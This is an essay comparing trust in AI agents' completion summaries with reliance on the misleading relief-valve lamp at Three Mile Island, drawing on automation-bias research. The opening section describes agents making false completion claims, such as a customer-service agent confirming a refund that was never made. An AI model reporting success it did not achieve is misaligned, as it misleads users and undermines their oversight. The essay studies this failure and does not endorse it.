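# User trust in AI agents' completion summaries compared with operator trust in indicator lights

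## Status signals, completion summaries and automation bias

People who hand work to a machine can seldom watch all of it, so they depend on a signal that the work has finished. Power station operators often rely on status indicators, which are lamps, gauges or flags with fixed meanings that show the state of a piece of equipment. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, usually get a completion summary instead, which is the agent's closing report of what it did and what resulted. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in automated equipment for decades, but research on completion summaries has only begun.

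On 28 March 1979, an indicator light went out in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. This meant that the power used to open a relief valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had closed (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The valve had stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

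Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the case of an airline's customer-service agent whose message to a customer confirmed a changed reservation and a refund of $686 to the customer's card. The airline's database held no record of it. (The work behind the example uses benchmarks, sets of test tasks in which a program plays the customer, so no real traveller went unpaid.)

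In both cases, whether a person should accept a report of success depends on how often the source is right and how likely the same report is after a failure. A lamp that goes dark whether or not the valve closes is no evidence about the valve, however well the lamp works. The same is true of a closing message that reads the same whether or not a refund was made. The stakes also matter, since a check takes time but an undetected failure may be much worse than the delay.

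### What an agent does, and what its user reads

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as one that plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. The definition excludes programs that only auto-complete code. An agent is built around a language model, which by itself produces only text. Some of that text is tool calls, or instructions to do things like look up a booking, issue a refund, edit a file or run a command. The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold, executes each instruction and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user. A trace is the record of the steps an agent took, including its tool calls and their results.

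Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the scaffold records the trace by logging each call as it happens, whereas the agent writes both its stated plan and its final report. The summary therefore comes from the same process that did the work. When a refund goes normally, the model writes a refund call, the database changes, a confirmation comes back, and the model tells the customer that the refund has gone through. But nothing in the basic loop stops the model from telling the customer the same thing when it never made the call, or when the call returned an error.

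Advani calls this false success, a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the state of the environment. Other studies use the terms overclaiming or unfaithful reporting. "False completion claim" can cover all of these: a statement by an agent that it did some work, or that the work succeeded, when the records or the state of the system show otherwise. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. According to Advani, such claims are troublesome in practice because they give no sign of failure. A confident closing message removes the reason to look further that a crash or an open refusal would give the customer.

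Length is much of the reason users don't read the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed SWE-chat, an existing public collection of real developers' coding sessions, in which the median session ran to 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. A user can read four claims in seconds, but reading 59 actions and their outputs can take longer than the user hoped to save by delegating, and many users have already moved on to something else. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a software engineer's remark about an agent's output. The study observed only four engineers, so the remark illustrates the attitude without establishing how common it is.

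A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave a different reason for not going through the agent's reasoning line by line: "The only thing that matters is the end". The developer still liked having the reasoning available. Another of their 17 interviewees reads and approves every line of code in serious projects, so the habit is not universal, though this interviewee is checking the agent's product rather than the trace of how the agent made it. Some users, such as airline customers in a chat window, normally have no trace to open.

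### The errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. A driver who follows a navigation app and no longer reads road signs shows this bias even when the app is right, because the bias lies in how the driver decides.

Published definitions of automation bias differ in emphasis. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, gives Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes discounting information that contradicts the automated output. The first definition fits a user who reads a completion summary and never opens the trace, while the second fits a user who opens the trace but explains away evidence against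 the summary. This difference matters in practice because clearer evidence in the trace won't help a user who never opens it.

Both sources divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. An omission error means missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, someone types "form" for "from", the spell-checker doesn't underline it, and the letter goes out with the mistake. A commission error means acting on an automated aid's wrong report although other evidence contradicts it, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

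A single completion summary can lead to errors of both commission and omission. Suppose the summary lists all tests as passed but omits that the agent deleted a configuration file. A user who ships the code despite a failed test visible in the next window makes an error of commission, and also makes an error of omission by overlooking the deletion. The dark lamp is harder to classify. If the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, they acted on a wrong report. If they took it as the absence of a warning, they missed a problem that the lamp didn't indicate. The categories suit aids that either raise an alarm or give advice, and a light going out has something of each.

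Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An example is someone whose computer backs up the family photographs every night, who keeps no other copy and has never opened a file from the backup. Rarely checking a very reliable device is sensible when little is at stake, so to judge whether someone is complacent, one has to know how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be, as well as how often they check. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Delegating a task to an agent in order to work on something else creates much the same condition, though this is an inference, since the review predates such agents.

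Three more terms concern the person's attitude and conduct. A traveller who believes that the railway's app gives the right platform trusts the app. Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as walking to platform 4 without looking at the departure board. Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as the traveller has done if the train leaves from platform 9. Overreliance is wider than commission error because it does not require contradicting evidence to be in view. A customer who believes the refund message and closes the chat has overrelied on it, even if no bank statement was at hand to contradict it.

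Older work on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) equates misuse with over-reliance and contrasts it with disuse, which false alarms often cause. Disuse also matters for completion summaries, because a user who repeats every step by hand after an agent finishes won't be misled by a false completion claim but will gain nothing from the agent. Relying less on a summary is an improvement only when the summary is wrong or the stakes justify the effort of checking.

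### Why trust and reliance need separate measurements

In everyday speech, trust covers both the belief and the act. Lee and See distinguished the two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that drew on research about trust between people as well as between people and machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable, and they defined reliance as a behaviour. To explain how trust leads to reliance, they borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

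Circumstances often prevent people's reliance on a system from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they do not trust, which is probably the more important case for AI agents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues explained that when an agent uses a software library the developer does not know, "I usually will have to trust the model". The developer used the word "trust" but was describing reliance. They accept the code because they lack the knowledge to judge it, and might well report low confidence in it on a questionnaire.

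Researchers therefore need different instruments for the two. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, recommend survey scales for trust, since an attitude is not open to direct observation, and recorded behaviour for reliance. One behavioural measure is the weight of advice. A person makes an estimate, sees the machine's, and then gives a final answer, and the measure is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

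weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a flat costs 300,000, sees a machine estimate of 400,000 and settles on 350,000, they have moved halfway towards the advice and so given it a weight of 0.5. This measure is hard to apply to completion summaries, because a user who was away while the agent worked rarely has a first estimate of whether the task succeeded. The closest behavioural equivalent is whether the user accepted the summary without checking it.

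Scharowski and colleagues note that researchers who use only questionnaires may assume that people who report trust will also rely on the system, while those who record only behaviour may infer an attitude that nobody holds. They cite two earlier studies that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other used a survey scale. Results from such studies can look contradictory when they concern different things.

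Some philosophers also argue that we can only rely on machines, not trust them, because trusting means accepting that the other party could betray us, and an object cannot intentionally betray anyone. Scharowski and colleagues also cite others who accept the word "trust" where people attribute intentions to an AI system. On that view, operators only rely on an indicator lamp, but a user who thinks of an agent as a colleague reporting back may trust it in the fuller sense. Whether users think of agents that way is an empirical question, and the definition of reliance holds whichever side is right.

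Lee and See add terms for describing mismatched trust. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability, so a user who feels equally sure of an agent after a two-line edit and after a night of unattended work has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function. It matters for completion summaries because doing a task and reporting on it are separate functions. A user can have excellent grounds for trusting an agent's code but much weaker grounds for trusting its account of which tests it ran.

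### Four measurable questions

Whether people trust an agent's summary more than an indicator light is too broad a question to answer as it stands. A signal that is wrong once a year but never checked can do more harm than one that is often wrong but always checked. Researchers can measure the answers to four narrower questions.

The information a signal carries depends on what produces it. An engineer can determine what a lamp indicates by tracing the wiring to find which physical event switches it. Checking a summary means comparing its text with the trace and the final state of the system to see which events it covers and which it omits. Neither check requires human subjects.

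Measuring how often a signal is wrong requires many such comparisons and care about what to count. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 80. It reports success on those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it failed. Half of its failures are then reported as successes, but only one in nine of its success reports is false. A user deciding whether to believe a success report needs the one-in-nine figure, while a researcher studying how agents fail needs the share of failures reported as successes.

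Testing how a signal's form affects belief requires experiments on people that keep the underlying facts fixed while changing the wording, for example from hesitant to confident or from a bare flag to a fluent paragraph. Such experiments can measure trust, reliance or both, and their results apply only to what they measured.

Measuring how often people check requires observing them and defining a check strictly. A check compares a claim with independent evidence, such as the valve's temperature or the contents of a database. Rereading the summary or asking the agent whether it is sure does not count. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about skimming the agent's closing list of changes and concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". To the extent that the agent wrote both the list and the reasons for it, their agreement shows little more than consistency. Test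 output is independent evidence if the test program produced it and the scaffold recorded it, but the agent's statement that the tests passed is another claim.

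## The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

### How the valve and its lamp worked

The cooling water in the reactor at Three Mile Island's second unit, TMI-2, was between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit. High pressure kept it liquid well above 212 degrees, the temperature at which water boils in an open pot. *An Extremely Small Malfunction and Then Something Terrible Happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979) compares this to a pressure cooker. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady. When the cooling water warmed, it expanded, and the water level in the pressurizer rose and compressed the steam above it.

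The pilot-operated relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer and let out steam when the pressure climbed too high. It opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), 100 psi above normal, and should have closed once the pressure fell back to 2,205. The steam went down a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. A second valve, the block valve, stood between the pressurizer and the relief valve so operators could stop the flow if the relief valve stuck open.

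A pilot-operated relief valve uses a small pilot valve to control a much larger main valve. Power to a solenoid, a coil that becomes a magnet when current flows, opens the pilot. This releases pressure from one side of the main valve, and the pressure on the other side pushes it open. To close the main valve, the controls cut the power. The pilot then closes, pressure builds up again behind the main valve, and the main valve should shut. Some accounts describe the lamp as showing that the power was off and others as showing that a signal to close had been sent, but these are the same event because cutting the power is the command to close.

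The lamp was lit only while the solenoid had power. It went out when the power was cut, which was the first step in closing the valve, so it would be dark even if the pilot or the main valve then jammed open. A burnt-out bulb would have looked the same. Judging by the chronology in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued eight days after the accident, the lamp was lit for at most about ten seconds that morning.

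According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, the plant added the lamp to the control room after an incident a year before the accident in which the relief valve stuck open. The lamp showed only whether the controls were still holding the valve open, so it could not detect a stuck valve. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the missing position indicator among the accident's causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

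### From 4:00 to 6:22 a.m.

Four men handled the accident's first two hours: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the shift foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. The accident began when pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. The table gives the sequence of events. Times before 4:11 come from adding the elapsed time to the time the first pump failed.

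| Clock time | What happened | Evidence available besides the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 | The feedwater pumps begin to stop, and the relief valve opens within seconds | Alarms, rising pressure, rising pressurizer level |
| about 4:00:49 | The valve should close but sticks open | Pressure keeps falling |
| about 4:02 | Emergency pumps start by themselves and inject about 1,000 gallons a minute | Pressure drops sharply while pressurizer level rises |
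| about 4:05 | Frederick stops one emergency pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute | Level goes off the top of its scale |
| about 4:06 | Water begins to boil in the reactor's cooling system | Level high, pressure low |
| 4:11 | Escaped water collects in the sump, the lowest point of the containment building | High-water alarm for the sump |
| 4:15 | A safety disc on the drain tank bursts | Drain-tank pressure, about 190 psi at the burst |
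| 4:20 | Steam displaces water around the fuel | Neutron count above normal, containment temperature and pressure rising |
| about 4:39 | Operators stop the sump pumps | More than six feet of water in the sump |
| soon after 5:00 | The main coolant pumps take in steam as well as water | The pumps shake violently |
| 5:14 and 5:41 | Operators stop the coolant pumps, two at a time | Level still high, pressure still low |
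| about 6:00 | Some of the metal tubes around the fuel have burst | Radiation alarms inside the containment building |
| 6:22 | Operators close the block valve | Pressure begins to rise |

Throughout this time the drain pipe below the relief valve was hotter than 200 degrees. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of what it held. Some of it left through a drain line that the operators had opened because they thought the system had too much water. The NRC chronology lists the relief valve as isolated at about 2.3 hours, within a few minutes of the later figure of 2 hours and 22 minutes.

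### What the crew made of the hot pipe

In the best-known account, the operators saw the lamp go out and believed it. The Kemeny Commission likewise found that the operators, "relying on the indicator light", thought the valve had closed and did not heed other indications. "Did not heed" could mean that they never looked at those indications, or that they looked and drew the wrong conclusion. The testimony about the drain pipe supports the second reading.

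The pipe's temperature was the most direct evidence available about the valve because steam leaving the valve had to pass through the pipe. In one emergency procedure, a pipe temperature of 200 degrees indicated an open relief valve. Under another, operators were to close the block valve when the pipe reached 130 degrees. Zewe remembered readings of around 230 degrees, and the recorded data went as high as 285. He knew about the readings and had an explanation for them.

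The explanation began with an old, slight leak in either the relief valve or another valve, which meant the pipe was usually hot. Zewe told the commission that he had found a reading of about 198 degrees in earlier logs and could remember some just over 200. With such readings ordinary, a limit of 200 gave almost no warning. The leak also kept the pipe far above 130 degrees in normal running, so under the stricter procedure the crew's colleagues had reason to shut the block valve long before 28 March. People will probably stop treating a limit as a limit if it is constantly exceeded for months.

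Even so, 230 degrees was higher than the usual reading. Zewe attributed the difference to the relief valve, which had just opened, as it was supposed to, and let hot steam into the pipe. He expected the pipe to take some time to cool below 200 degrees.

For the first few minutes, it was reasonable to think that leftover heat explained the hot pipe. But that heat should soon have started to fade, so the explanation became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. It also assumed that the valve had shut, which was still in doubt. The lamp probably did its harm here, by leading the crew to start from that assumption and interpret the temperature to fit it.

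This resembles the form of automation bias in which people discount contradictory evidence. But the lamp was one influence among several, and there is no way to isolate its effect. The crew might have blamed the leak even without it.

### Other evidence in the control room

The water in the sump was a second clue, and Frederick did check it. A caller from the neighbouring auxiliary building told him that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water, and the control room computer gave him the same reading. This confirmed that the water was there but not where it came from. Since it might be radioactive, he sensibly recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building, but this did not stop the leak.

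The drain tank stood between the relief valve and the sump, so its readings could have helped operators trace the water in the sump to the valve. Pressure in the tank rose until its safety disc burst, a quarter of an hour into the accident. But the tank's gauges were behind the main control panel, out of sight of an operator at the front. The Kemeny Commission criticized the panel's layout in general terms, noting that some key indicators were on the back, and IChemE lists the tank's level indicator among the inadequate instruments. An operator could have walked round to read the gauges, but one who believed the relief valve was shut had little reason to with so much else going on.

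More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Faust later told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale. The commission noted that Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it, and had never systematically tested the control room design against a serious accident.

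An operator also missed two lights that were correct, so the accident is not simply a case of people believing indicator lights. The two lights showed that valves on the emergency feedwater lines were closed, so no water could reach the steam generators. The operator noticed 14 seconds into the accident that the emergency pumps were running, but he missed both lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why he missed the other. About eight minutes in, someone realized that no water was getting through. Faust scanned the valve lights, found the two closed valves and opened them.

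So within ten minutes the same crew had overlooked two correct lights and accepted a misleading one. Once Faust looked at the correct lights, he knew which valves to open. Checking the relief-valve lamp again would not have helped the operators, because it would still have been dark. The next section covers laboratory research on what makes operators look again.

### Why the water level misled them

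The reactor had an emergency system, high pressure injection, to replace water lost in a loss-of-coolant accident such as the one the stuck-open relief valve caused. Its two large pumps started at about 4:02, and within about two and a half minutes the operators had cut the flow to less than a tenth of what it had been. They based that decision largely on the pressurizer level and very little on the lamp.

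The crew had no direct measure of how much water was in the reactor. They inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, which usually works because the two are connected and the rest of the system is normally full. That morning the inference failed because the hot water started to boil as the pressure fell, and steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed a high level, but the level was high partly because the reactor was losing its water to steam.

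Frederick told the commission that the rapid rise "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". The gauge appeared to show too much water, and instructors had taught the operators not to let the system "go solid". That meant filling completely with water and losing the cushion of steam in the pressurizer, which would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the system.

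Falling pressure should have made them doubt this, because a system that is filling up does not normally lose pressure. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, said he had never seen level so high and pressure so low together. The crew had not met this combination in operation or simulator training either. The Essex report, a human-factors study used in an NRC (1979) review of the accident, found that the procedures gave no guidance on overriding automatic injection, or on when to stop the coolant pumps while level was high and pressure low. According to the study, nuclear procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age". The Kemeny Commission found that the plant's own procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the result was a loss-of-coolant accident unless someone closed the block valve.

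The pressurizer level had apparently misled a different crew in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell and the level rose, and the operators there also interfered with the injection, apparently because of the rising level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power there were no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its water cover. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, each analysed the danger more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, but nobody passed a warning on to the other plants.

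### How much of the delay the investigators blamed on the lamp

The official findings do not include an estimate of how much of the 2 hours and 22 minutes that the valve stayed open was due to the lamp. The Kemeny Commission treats reliance on the lamp as one reason the crew did not know the valve was open. In a separate finding on the plant's management, the commission says only that the lamp "contributed to the confusion" and lists it with several other neglected problems. It concludes that timely attention to all of them would probably have prevented the accident.

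The NRC's first analysis, a preliminary bulletin, did not mention the relief-valve lamp in its list of failures or its twelve instructions. It listed six human, design and mechanical failures, including the stuck valve, the misleading pressurizer level and the premature end of injection. It ordered plants with the same make of reactor to tell operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone. Once low pressure had triggered injection, operators could stop it only under one of two conditions. Either two low-pressure pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute with conditions stable for 20 minutes, or the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at the current pressure. The NRC may have left out the lamp only because it had not yet traced the wiring, but the bulletin's priorities match the commission's later judgement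 about what wrecked the reactor.

The Kemeny Commission was definite that there would have been no core damage if the operators had not throttled the injection, even with the relief valve stuck open. Closing the block valve early would also have saved the reactor. The lamp therefore helps to explain why the leak went on for so long, while the level gauge and the training explain why it led to severe damage even though the emergency system could have replaced the lost water. A lamp that showed the valve's real position might well have prevented the accident, since the operators only needed to close one more valve. But given what happened with the two feedwater lights, it is not certain that anyone would have noticed the lamp in the first few minutes.

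It remains unclear what finally led the crew to close the block valve. Shortly after 6:00 a.m. Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the plant, asked on a conference call whether it was shut. Kunder didn't know, sent someone to find out, and was told that it was. Frederick testified at one point that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and at another that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to do. In these accounts, no one worked out that the lamp was wrong. If the suggestion came from Rogers or the new supervisor, its source was someone who had not spent two hours explaining away the pipe temperature, and that may have mattered more than any single reading.

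By then the damage was well under way. The water had dropped below the top of the core by 6:15, and the crew did not restore strong water injection until almost an hour after closing the valve. The Kemeny Commission could reconstruct these events in part because the manufacturer had installed a temporary data recorder during the plant's start-up and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

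### Direct indication of valve position

The NRC addressed the lamp in its action plan after the accident. According to the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, Item II.D.3 called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to show the position of the relief and safety valves in the control room. The agency later clarified the item in NUREG-0737. A plant could comply with a reliable detector of valve position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe, but an indication that the solenoid had lost power would not be enough.

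Engineers can check a valve's actual position with switches that the valve's own movement operates. *Position Indication Circuitry*, a chapter from a training handbook, describes limit switches and reed switches, which give simple open and closed indications, as well as devices that measure positions in between. A second method is to detect escaping steam. By February 1980, the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, had an interim report on one way to do this, *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position*. A sensor on or near the pipe picks up the noise of escaping fluid, so operators can detect a valve that has stuck open even if the controls have commanded it to close.

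The NRC also addressed some of the other weaknesses. NUREG-0737 required a continuous indication of the water level in the containment building, the reading that Frederick had received by telephone. Under a related item, according to the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*, block valves had to be able to close against a stuck-open relief valve. Otherwise, operators could know about a leak and still be unable to stop it with the backup valve. Plants also had to review their control rooms for faults in layout, alarms and displays.

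The position-indication requirement was open to dispute. The BWR Owners' Group represents operators of boiling-water reactors, a different type from the one at Three Mile Island. In 2004 it submitted *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* to the NRC after evaluating the benefit of a separate post-accident indicator.

Direct indicators can also be wrong. The training handbook states that conditions around the equipment can affect their accuracy, a limit switch shows only the position of the part that touches it, and a sensor that detects flow by sound may pick up a small leak as well as an open valve. The new indicators are still an improvement because they respond to the valve's movement or to the steam going through it, rather than to an order sent to the valve, as the old lamp did. A valve that is stuck open will look closed on one of them only if the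 indicator also fails.

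## How reliability and effort decide whether a status signal is checked

Even a lamp wired to the valve itself is occasionally wrong, so operators still have to decide when to check it against a second instrument. They can't check every lamp this way, because each check takes attention away from something else. A simple model shows when a check is worth the effort, and laboratory experiments show how closely people follow the model.

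### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a report of success is false, and L the loss from accepting a false one. Let c be the cost of a check, which is mostly time and attention, and d the chance that the check reveals a false report. An operator who never checks can expect to lose q × L per report. An operator who checks always pays c, and still suffers the loss if the report is false and the check misses it, so the expected cost is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that a check pays when:

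q × d × L > c

Here q is the share of success reports that are false, which was one in nine in the earlier example of an agent with 100 tasks. The model simplifies by assuming that a check never makes a true report look false, and that anyone who finds the problem avoids the whole loss.

Suppose a control-room lamp goes dark to show that a valve has closed, and the operator can confirm this by reading the temperature of the pipe below the valve. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the lamp is wrong once in every 10,000 times it goes dark. The temperature reveals an open valve nine times out of ten, an undetected leak costs $100,000, and taking the reading costs $15 in lost time. On average, a check saves 1/10,000 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $9, which is less than the $15 it costs. The table shows the results for other invented values, with the cost of a check kept at $15.

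| Case | q | d | L | Average saving from a check | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp described above | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $9 | No |
| A less reliable lamp | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | $100,000 | $90 | Yes |
| The less reliable lamp, with a poor temperature sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $10 | No |
| The original lamp, on a valve whose failure could wreck the plant | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $10 million | $900 | Yes |

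With the original sensor and stakes, checking is worth the money only if the lamp is wrong more than once in 6,000 times. Below that rate, a sensible operator would not check the lamp unless something else looked odd. If the lamp is wrong once in 10,000 times and the operator consults it 1,000 times a year, checking every time costs $15,000 a year and saves an average of $9,000. Never checking is cheaper, but the lamp will mislead the operator about once in ten years. An investigator will then correctly find that a $15 reading would probably have prevented a $100,000 loss, even though not checking was the better policy.

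The value of q also depends on what else the operator knows. Suppose an unusual noise is ten times as likely when the valve is open as when it is shut. Hearing it raises q from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and a check that was not worth making now saves, on average, six times the effort it takes. The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island was a reason to raise q in the same way.

Operators rarely know q and have to estimate it from experience, which can take a long time. A device that is wrong 14 per cent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of giving 20 correct reports in a row. Operators who have stopped checking learn even more slowly, because they discover a false report only if they notice its consequences. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe how reduced checking can reinforce itself. Correct advice raises trust, and people who trust an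 aid more put less effort into checking it. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, so they check even less.

### Monitoring alongside other work

How much effort a check takes depends on what else a person has to do, and one of the earliest experiments on complacency shows how much this can matter. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

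After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. The model would predict this for c, since looking at the gauges takes little effort when there is nothing else to look at.

The model accounts for q less well. A routine that is always at the low level misses more malfunctions than one that spends half its time at the high level, so people have more reason to check it. Yet people were worse at noticing failures when reliability was constant. Perhaps they get used to a routine that performs consistently, even if poorly, and look again when its performance changes. That is a guess about what the participants were thinking, and detection is only indirect evidence of how often they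 looked.

In an experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes how 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the session's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake, and that their other instruments were always accurate.

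| Result, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid made an omission error on about two in five opportunities and a commission error on about two in three. Only one of them followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six. The trade magazine Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called the results a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. But the group with the aid got about five more events right overall, because the aid was usually correct and people without it missed many ordinary events. Whether to install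 such an aid would depend on which events were dangerous to miss.

Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain the participants' errors, because they underestimated its reliability. Its announcements and instructions were each 94 per cent reliable, but the participants put both figures at around 82 per cent. They still followed the aid, which shows that reliance can go further than trust.

The model partly explains this result. People without the aid could catch events only by watching the gauges, while people with it gained from watching them only on the 12 events that the aid got wrong, so each look was worth much less to them. L was also small, since the participants were students earning course credit and a mistake had no real consequences. But any effort saved by people with the aid had no visible benefit, since they tracked the target no better than the others and found the work just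 as difficult.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulated emergency. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays replace most of the dials. In one event, the pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down an engine because of the message, even though they had been reminded of five other signs of an engine fire.

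A pilot who ignores a real fire risks far more than one who shuts down a good engine, which is a reason to act on a fire warning if there is no time to check it. But the other indications were in the cockpit, and a quick look at them was worth the delay to avoid shutting down the wrong engine. Mosier and colleagues also varied whether pilots would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable causes people to check, because careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

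### Responding to an alarm and relying on its silence

An alarm system can be wrong by sounding when there is no problem or by staying silent when there is one. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) therefore separates two responses to an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. If a cockpit has a warning for carburettor ice, which can stop the engine, the pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on and relies on the system by not looking for ice the rest of the time. Most research on trust uses "reliance" more broadly, so "relying on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

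The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island fits the second case better. If it had stayed lit for too long, the crew would have had a reason to close the block valve, but a dark lamp gave them no reason to act. The lamp isn't exactly like a silent alarm, because an alarm can be silent for months. The lamp went out just when the valve was due to close, so the crew could easily take it as confirmation that the valve had closed. An agent's report of success similarly gives users no reason to act.

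Checking whether an alarm is right to be silent usually takes more effort than checking one that sounds. When an alarm sounds, the operator knows when to look and often where. An operator who doubts a silent alarm has no particular moment to look, so they have to keep checking, spending effort c each time. The lamp was easier to check than most silent alarms because it changed at a definite time, after which a few temperature readings over several minutes would have been enough to check it.

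False alarms mainly discourage compliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and did better at tracking, presumably because they interrupted it less often.

Missed alarms have a different effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it gave an alarm, diagnosed the cause and suggested a repair. Participants could check the system at any time, but each reading was hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the researchers could record exactly what they looked at.

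All participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it missed two of ten faults for one group and none for the other. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The results come from 23 engineering students.

Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training watched more closely while it was silent than students who had only heard a warning, making about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. In the test, 18 per cent of the first group overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 80 per cent of the second group. For the second fault it missed, the figures were 18 and 22 per cent. The students who had only heard a warning seem to have learned from the aid's first failure in the test.

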